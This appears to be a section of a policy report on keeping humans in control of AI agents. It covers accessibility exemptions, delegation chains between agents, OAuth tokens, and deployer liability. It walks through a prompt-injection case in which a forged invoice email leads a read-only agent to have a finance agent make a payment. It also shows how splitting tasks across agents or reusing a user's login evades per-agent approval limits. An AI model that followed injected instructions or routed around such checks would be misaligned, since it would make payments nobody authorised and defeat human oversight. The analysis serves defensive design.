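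The WCAG 2.2 criterion explained in W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* bars sites from requiring users to remember a password, copy out a code or solve a puzzle to log in, unless they offer an alternative or a way to get help, such as a password manager. The criterion makes an exception for recognising objects, so "select all images with cars" can satisfy it even though a blind person can't see the pictures. A stricter criterion, described in W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*, removes that exception.

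These criteria concern logging in, so they may not cover a check in the middle of a task. A law requiring presence checks could apply the criteria to those checks too. That would rule out making someone type a code by hand, which might otherwise seem a good way to exclude software. Device signatures would still be allowed, because W3C doesn't count them as cognitive tests and gives WebAuthn as an example of an acceptable method.

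### Google Play's rule on autonomous apps

Google Play, the main Android app store, already restricts autonomous apps but exempts accessibility tools. The accessibility interface gives an app broad control of a phone, and Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* (2026) describes banking malware that uses it to steal login codes and make transactions without the owner's knowledge. Google's clarification of the rule took effect on January 28, 2026. Google's *Preview* of the change gives similar reasons for the restriction, including that autonomous apps can act without the user's knowledge or consent.

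Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* bars apps from using the API to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". It also lets verified accessibility tools act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping disabled people.

The three verbs in the ban roughly match the start, plan and approval tests, but Google doesn't say whether an app must do all three by itself to break the rule. If it must, an assistant that plans and makes a purchase after a spoken request is allowed, because the user initiated the purchase. But then Google wouldn't have needed an exception for scripts, which never plan. The exception suggests that doing fewer than all three can break the rule, although Google may have included it only for clarity.

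An app qualifies for the exemption only if its primary purpose is to help disabled people. Screen readers, switch systems and voice input for people with motor impairments qualify. Automation tools and password managers don't, nor does a general-purpose voice assistant, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. To claim the exemption, the developer sets a flag in the app, then completes a form about the disabilities the app addresses and submits a video of the app in use.

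The table applies the stricter reading to five apps that the accountant might use.

| App | Who chooses the actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Script that presses "pay" whenever a bill arrives | The person who wrote the script | Allowed |
| Voice-control tool for people with motor impairments, obeying single commands | The accountant | Allowed |
| The same tool with an agent that picks and orders groceries | Mostly the agent | Allowed if this serves the tool's core purpose |
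| General voice assistant with the same agent | Mostly the agent | Barred |
| General voice assistant, obeying single commands | The accountant | Probably allowed, with disclosure and consent |

The grocery agent is allowed in the exempt app but not in the general assistant, even if the accountant gives it the same instruction and supervises it equally closely. The exemption depends on what the developer designed the app for, not on who uses it or how much control they have. A user without a disability could install the exempt app and let its agent work unsupervised, while someone who depends on the general assistant would lose the agent.

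Google still has good reasons to judge apps by their purpose. Its reviewers can examine an app's description and video before anyone installs it, and users don't have to prove a disability. But purpose isn't a sharp criterion. W3C notes that the distinction between assistive technology and mainstream software is "not absolute". Google's own developer guide uses a wider definition than its store and includes people who are only temporarily unable to use a device fully.

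A narrow exemption also affects many legitimate apps. In 2017, Google told developers to justify their use of Android's accessibility interface or face removal from the store. It then paused enforcement for 30 days, according to Android Authority's *Google hits pause on new Google Play accessibility services enforcement*. Android 17 itself blocks apps that aren't classified as accessibility tools from using the interface, but only for people who turn on a security setting called Advanced Protection, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*. A disabled person who relies on an ordinary automation app may have to choose between that app and the extra security.

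A model provider would find such an exemption harder to enforce. Android controls whether an app can use the interface, whereas a provider's server can identify an app only by the credentials the app sends. The provider could issue special credentials to verified tools, but other software could copy them.

The exemption may also leave disabled people with less protection. It lets accessibility tools act autonomously, though their users may be the least able to monitor them, since agents give blind people little feedback that they can follow. The participant who wanted the agent to ask before important clicks would need a confirmation rule that also covered accessibility tools.

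### Other ways to accommodate disabled users

A provider could instead exempt individuals or certain kinds of input, or offer everyone several ways to confirm an action.

| Design | Privacy | Abuse | People it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the app by purpose | Nobody has to prove a disability | A developer can misstate the purpose | Disabled people who use general tools |
| Exempt the person | The user must disclose a disability | A company can run agents on an exempt employee's account | People without proof, or with a temporary injury |
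| Exempt the kind of input | The input reveals the use of assistive technology | A script can imitate the input | Users of any tool left off the list |
| Offer several ways to confirm | No disclosure needed | An attacker can choose the weakest method | People who can't use any of the methods |

Exempting people with disabilities gives the exemption to those who need it, but a disability doesn't show that someone is supervising the AI. The accountant could start the AI on the backlog and leave for a meeting, like anyone else.

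Exempting a kind of input requires detecting it, which accessibility specialists have resisted for years. Roselli (2014), in *On Screen Reader Detection*, objected that the same logic would require detecting magnifiers, braille displays, on-screen keyboards and voice recognition. Contributors to a discussion at Mozilla also feared that websites would give screen-reader users a reduced version. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Analytics Tools Can't Track Screen Readers* treats the use of assistive technology as sensitive information that nobody should collect without telling the user. Abuse is an even bigger problem for a refusal rule, because a simple script also produces clicks with no mouse movement.

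Offering several ways to confirm is the best of these designs for most people. Everyone gets the same options, so choosing a face scan over a fingerprint reveals little about the user. W3C recommends a choice of methods because a website may not know which ones a user has available. The accountant who can't press a sensor could approve a payment with a face scan, which unlocks the same kind of device signature. The provider shouldn't accept a spoken "yes" without other evidence, even though it would be more convenient, because a script could play a recording.

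Some people won't be able to use any of the methods without help. The provider could let them name an assistant to confirm for them, but the assistant would then have the power to approve payments.

### Carrying out a decision or making it

Accommodations for assistive tools are easiest to justify when the tool only carries out what the user has decided. If an accountant says "pay Harlow Supplies $4,200 for invoice 301", the payee, amount and purpose are settled, and the software only has to fill in the form. If the accountant says "pay whatever looks right", the agent has to decide which invoices are valid, so the instruction delegates a judgement, as it would if anyone else gave it.

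*Insight* (2026), a paper on phone accessibility, describes GPTVoiceTasker, which completes multi-step tasks from voice commands. This could help people who struggle with fine movements, but software that works out the steps may have to choose between options the user never mentioned.

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long study in which four blind or low-vision people used a web agent that sometimes made choices for them. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent decided which to buy without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. Of the tasks the agent could attempt, 13% had several options that fitted the request and 19% left out necessary details.

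A sighted user might have spotted the alternatives on the screen, so Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that looks for unresolved choices at each step and pauses to describe them. In a test with ten blind or low-vision people, it helped them complete more tasks and choose options closer to their preferences than other agents did, including OpenAI's Operator. The user makes part of the decision during these pauses, but a model still determines which choices trigger one.

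*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should have authority over consequential decisions. A rule could also separate the two by letting an agent navigate and fill in forms freely, while applying the plan test to the payee and amount.

A person can feel in control without having made the decision. *Control Without Control* (2026) examines two assistive robots for people with motor impairments that respond to natural cues, such as the user's behaviour, instead of explicit commands. The design reduced users' workload and preserved their sense of control. This benefits people who find every command tiring, but the robots would count as autonomous under an approval test.

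Blind users face a further difficulty if the agent also describes the screen. A screen reader reads out the text on the screen, whereas an agent may summarise an invoice wrongly and then ask for approval based on that mistake. The provider's confirmation page should work with an ordinary screen reader, so the user can check the payee and amount without relying on the agent that proposed them.

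## Chains of agents with a human at only one end

A request for confirmation protects the company only if it reaches a person. When one agent instructs another, the second agent's requests go back to the first, which may approve them itself. In the two-agent version of the invoice job, the employee talks only to the intake agent, which instructs the paying agent.

### How one agent instructs another

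An agent can call on another agent with a tool call, much as it would open an inbox:

1. The employee writes "Process this week's invoices" to the intake agent.
2. The intake agent reads the invoices, then writes a tool call that asks for a second agent and includes the message "Pay invoices 301 to 340".
3. The harness opens a new conversation with a model and puts that message under the label "user".
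4. The paying agent makes the payments and writes a report, which the harness returns to the intake agent as a tool result.

The second model receives an ordinary request from a "user" whose identity it can't verify. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this arrangement as normal. In its example, a chatbot becomes a specialist agent's user when it asks that agent a medical question.

Information can disappear at each handover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure much like the invoice job. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so every identity check succeeds and the payment goes through,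 although nobody authorised it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of somebody who has no right to them.

Chains can be much longer than this. Osmani describes manager agents that start work when a new task arrives or a timer fires, send out worker agents, check the results, and bring only the exceptions to a person. Some people may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way.

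### A human at the start

A person who sets the goal but sees none of the agents' actions authorises the work without reviewing it. For example, an employee might decide that the company should process its invoices without deciding that it should send $4,200 to a particular account.

The manager who delegates the backlog is in a similar position, except that the agent making those payments has the manager's own words, while the paying agent in the chain has only what the intake agent wrote. If the employee said "pay everything except Harlow Supplies" and the intake agent left out the exception, the paying agent can't follow it. As an illustration, if each handover preserved such a condition 95% of the time, the condition would survive four handovers about 81% of the time (0.95^4).

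### A human at the end

A person who reviews only the final result can reject it, but can't undo what the agents did along the way. Suppose agents make 40 payments at ten in the morning, and a supervisor gets a report listing them at five in the afternoon. The supervisor can correct the accounts and switch off the agents, but can no longer stop the payments.

Final review works well when nothing irreversible happens before it. A contract drafted by several agents has no legal effect until somebody signs it. But while drafting it, the agents may have emailed the other side or sent confidential terms to an outside service, and rejecting the draft wouldn't undo either.

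The reviewer may also depend on the agents' account of what they did. Osmani calls this "summary substitution" and recommends giving reviewers the evidence they would need for a full manual review, such as the changes themselves, test results and logs.

### A test for the whole chain

One way to test a chain is to draw it as a graph. The nodes are people, agents, effects, and outside inputs such as emails and timers. An arrow connects one node to another if the first can influence the second. The chain counts as human-controlled only if every path to an irreversible effect passes through a human decision.

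A "human decision" here means that a person sees the particular effect before it happens and can refuse it, and that no agent can change the effect after the person has reviewed it. Under a looser definition, the employee's first instruction would count, and almost any chain that a person started would pass. A program can apply the test by deleting every human decision from the graph and searching for a remaining route to an irreversible effect. If it finds one, the chain fails. The search takes time roughly proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, so even a chain of thousands of agents would be easy to check.

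The two-agent version has at least two paths to a payment:

- employee → intake agent → paying agent → payment
- supplier's email → intake agent → paying agent → payment

Neither path includes a human decision about the payment, so the chain fails. A forger would use the second path. The company could add a clerk, but the result would depend on where in the chain the clerk was placed.

| Where the clerk decides | Result |
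|---|---|
| Before the intake agent starts | Fails, because there are no payments to look at yet |
| Between the two agents, on a list of payments | Passes if software blocks any payment that isn't on the list |
| Between the paying agent and the bank | Passes |
| After the bank has paid | Fails, because the money has gone |

Overlooking one arrow can change the result. Suppose the clerk approves a list of suppliers and amounts, but the paying agent looks up account numbers in the inbox. A forged email with a new account number would then affect the payment without going through the clerk.

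The requirement is stricter than having a human at the start of the chain. *SentinelAgent* (2026), which proposes a security system for government agents, defines a delegation chain as a series of linked permission tokens, starting with one from a human user. The employee's chain could meet that definition but still fail the graph test.

The test gives a clear answer once a rule lists the irreversible effects, which should include disclosing confidential information. But it only checks where the human decisions are, so a chain in which a clerk approves payments without reading them would still pass. It also requires a complete graph, and agents can add to the graph while they work by calling new agents.

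### One person and 20 agents

Suppose one person directs 20 worker agents through a manager agent. Each worker takes 50 actions, and the person then spends ten minutes reviewing the result, an average of 0.6 seconds for each of the 1,000 actions. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours. If each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000).

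Reviewing only the irreversible actions would help. If 40 of the 1,000 actions are payments, the person has 15 seconds for each. But the person must review the payments before they go out, so the agents would have to wait.

Each worker can still pass a test applied to one agent at a time. In the table, the workers take turns, and each runs for ten minutes.

| Local test | Each worker | The whole chain |
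|---|---|---|
| A user started the run | Passes, with the manager agent as its user | A person gave one instruction at the start |
| No more than 50 actions since the user's last message | 50 actions | 1,000 actions since the person's last message |
| No more than 30 minutes since the user's last message | 10 minutes | 200 minutes since the person's last message |
| The user approves each payment | The manager agent approves | No person approves |

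The last row would also defeat an autonomy certificate, because an agent certified at L4 could get all its approvals from another agent.

Splitting the work further would get around a stricter limit, as it would a time limit, so the server would need information about how the separate calls are connected and where in the chain the people are.

### Tokens that name a person and an agent

OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your calendar" prompts, lets a program use part of someone's account without their password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that defines what it can access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can exchange one token for another when it needs to call another service.

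They distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the employee. With delegation, the token names both. A delegation token for the invoice job could contain:

- `sub`, the employee on whose behalf the work is done
- `act`, the paying agent, which is acting now
- another `act` inside the first, for the intake agent, which acted earlier.

Jones and colleagues require services to treat the earlier actors in this record as information only and to ignore them when deciding on access. A server that refused a payment because of an agent earlier in the chain would be breaking the standard. The exchange also doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the employee's access may not cancel the paying agent's. The employee's name doesn't show that the employee is present, since the standard allows programs to renew tokens while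 the user is away.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the user signs a third that refers to both and states what the agent may do. An outside service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent and check whom the agent represents and what that person has permitted.

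They also consider agents that instruct other agents. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of the permission, such as read-only access to one set of transactions. Either the user or the first agent then approves that interpretation. If the first agent approves it, the exchange leaves a clear record, but no person has checked the second step.

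*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. It concludes that existing methods of identity management work well inside one organisation while the user is present, but fall short when agents work after the user has left or across organisations. It recommends narrowing an agent's permissions at every handover. Some token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token without contacting the issuer, but there is then no clear way to cancel all the copies at once.

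The white paper also describes a method that could make the two-agent chain pass the graph test. The paying agent asks an identity service for permission, the service sends a request to the employee's phone, and the agent waits for the answer. The drawback is approval fatigue, since one person might have dozens of agents.

### Standards work in 2026

Several newer proposals aim to make the chain itself verifiable. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a chain from narrowing the authority that passes along it. *AIP* (2026) does both. Each agent adds a signed block to the token, and verification fails if the block grants more authority than the one before. *AgentCap* (2026) also checks every link for revoked permissions. But in *AIP* either a human or a system can sign the first block, so a valid chain may not include a person.

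*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol that records delegation but doesn't enforce the limits on it. The record starts with the person who authorised the work and what they authorised, followed by a signed entry for each agent. In the first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry doesn't prove that the agent it names wrote it.

Official standards are less advanced. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June, proposes rules that the existing standard lacks for preserving and validating a chain through repeated exchanges. Some of the six versions it offers disclose only part of the chain, which protects privacy but could hide the agents a refusal rule is meant to find. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), notes that existing specifications have no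 consistent way to classify types of actor. A server therefore can't rely on a token to show whether an actor is a person or an AI.

In October, the US standards institute NIST published ten principles for agent identity, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They include making every agent traceable to whoever launched it, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. In November, a World Bank specialist described similar gaps in government systems, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The specialist rated the systems' ability to authenticate the person approving an action as strong, and their ability to establish whom an agent represents as partial. The ability to confirm that a particular action falls within the agent's authority was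 still "to be built".

The table compares what a server could learn from four kinds of record.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The issuer accepts that this agent acts for this employee | Whether the employee has seen the payment |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | The employee gave this agent certain permissions | Whether a person checked any permissions the agent passed on |
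| *AIP* | No agent passed on more authority than it received | Whether a person started the chain |
| Dalugoda's protocol | Nobody without the issuer's key has altered the record | Whether the payment fits what the person authorised |

None of these records shows that a person approved the payment. A device signature covering the payee and amount is much better evidence, and it makes seeing the whole chain less important. If the bank holds every payment until the employee signs for it, a person must approve each one, however many agents handled the request first. The tokens would still help the bank work out which employee to ask.

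This works for payments because they all have to go through the bank. An agent could leak a contract to any of millions of websites, few of which would require a signature before accepting it.

### Chains across providers and local models

Suppose the intake agent runs on one provider's model and the paying agent on another's. The first provider receives the employee's request and the invoices but no record of the payment. The second receives an instruction to pay without the employee's request, so neither provider can reconstruct the whole chain.

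The agents could carry a token from one provider to the other, but the second provider would have to trust whoever issued it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so they can't automatically check that each handover narrowed the permissions. It concluded that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised a particular action after three or four handovers. The current version of AP2, the payment protocol, excludes delegation between shopping agents.

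A locally run model makes the gap worse, because no provider can record its part of the chain or refuse to run it. If the employee has given a local intake agent their password, the agent can log in to the second provider as the employee and start a new request. The second provider's server would then record a short chain with a person at the start. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports a NIST warning from August that agents running under a user's local account can easily pass as that user.

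A server could refuse any request without a complete set of tokens. But an agent with the employee's login might be able to get a new token that names only the employee. Requiring a device signature for each payment would stop this, as long as the agent couldn't operate the device.

### A duty on whoever deploys the chain

A provider may see only part of a chain, so a law could instead put the duty on the deployer, the company or person that sets up the chain. Surapani and colleagues describe the deployer as the party that selects the models and tools, sets the policies and provides the credentials. The deployer is therefore usually best placed to draw the graph before anything runs and put a clerk where all the paths to the bank meet.

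The duty might require the deployer to list every irreversible effect, have a named person decide on each one before it happens, keep the records, and repeat the process whenever the tools change. It would also apply to chains that use several providers or a local model.

Existing law offers some support. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the airline responsible. But South and colleagues are uncertain how the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, will apply to autonomous systems. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

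A serious practical weakness is that many deployers don't know what their agents are doing. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern AI agents but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. Only 24.4% had full visibility of how their agents communicated with one another, and the rest would struggle to draw an accurate graph. Strict requirements could reduce visibility, because employees whose agents don't qualify may move them to tools that the company doesn't monitor.

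Liability also works mostly after the event. It gives a careful company a reason to add a clerk, but it doesn't stop a payment at a company that hasn't added one. It does little against a thief nobody can find or a disaster too large for any company to pay for. A company might also comply by naming a clerk to approve everything and take the blame, which is the risk Elish describes.

When a chain crosses companies, it is also harder to decide who the deployer is. A shop's agent might order goods from a wholesaler's agent, which then books a lorry through a haulier's agent. Each company controls part of the chain and may assume that somebody at another company approved the order. A law could make each company responsible for the irreversible effects of its own agents, regardless of whose agent made the request. The haulier would then need either a signed approval from the shop or a decision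 by its own staff. This would stop companies from relying on approvals that nobody gave, but it would also add a human decision to every routine delivery unless the law exempted small orders.
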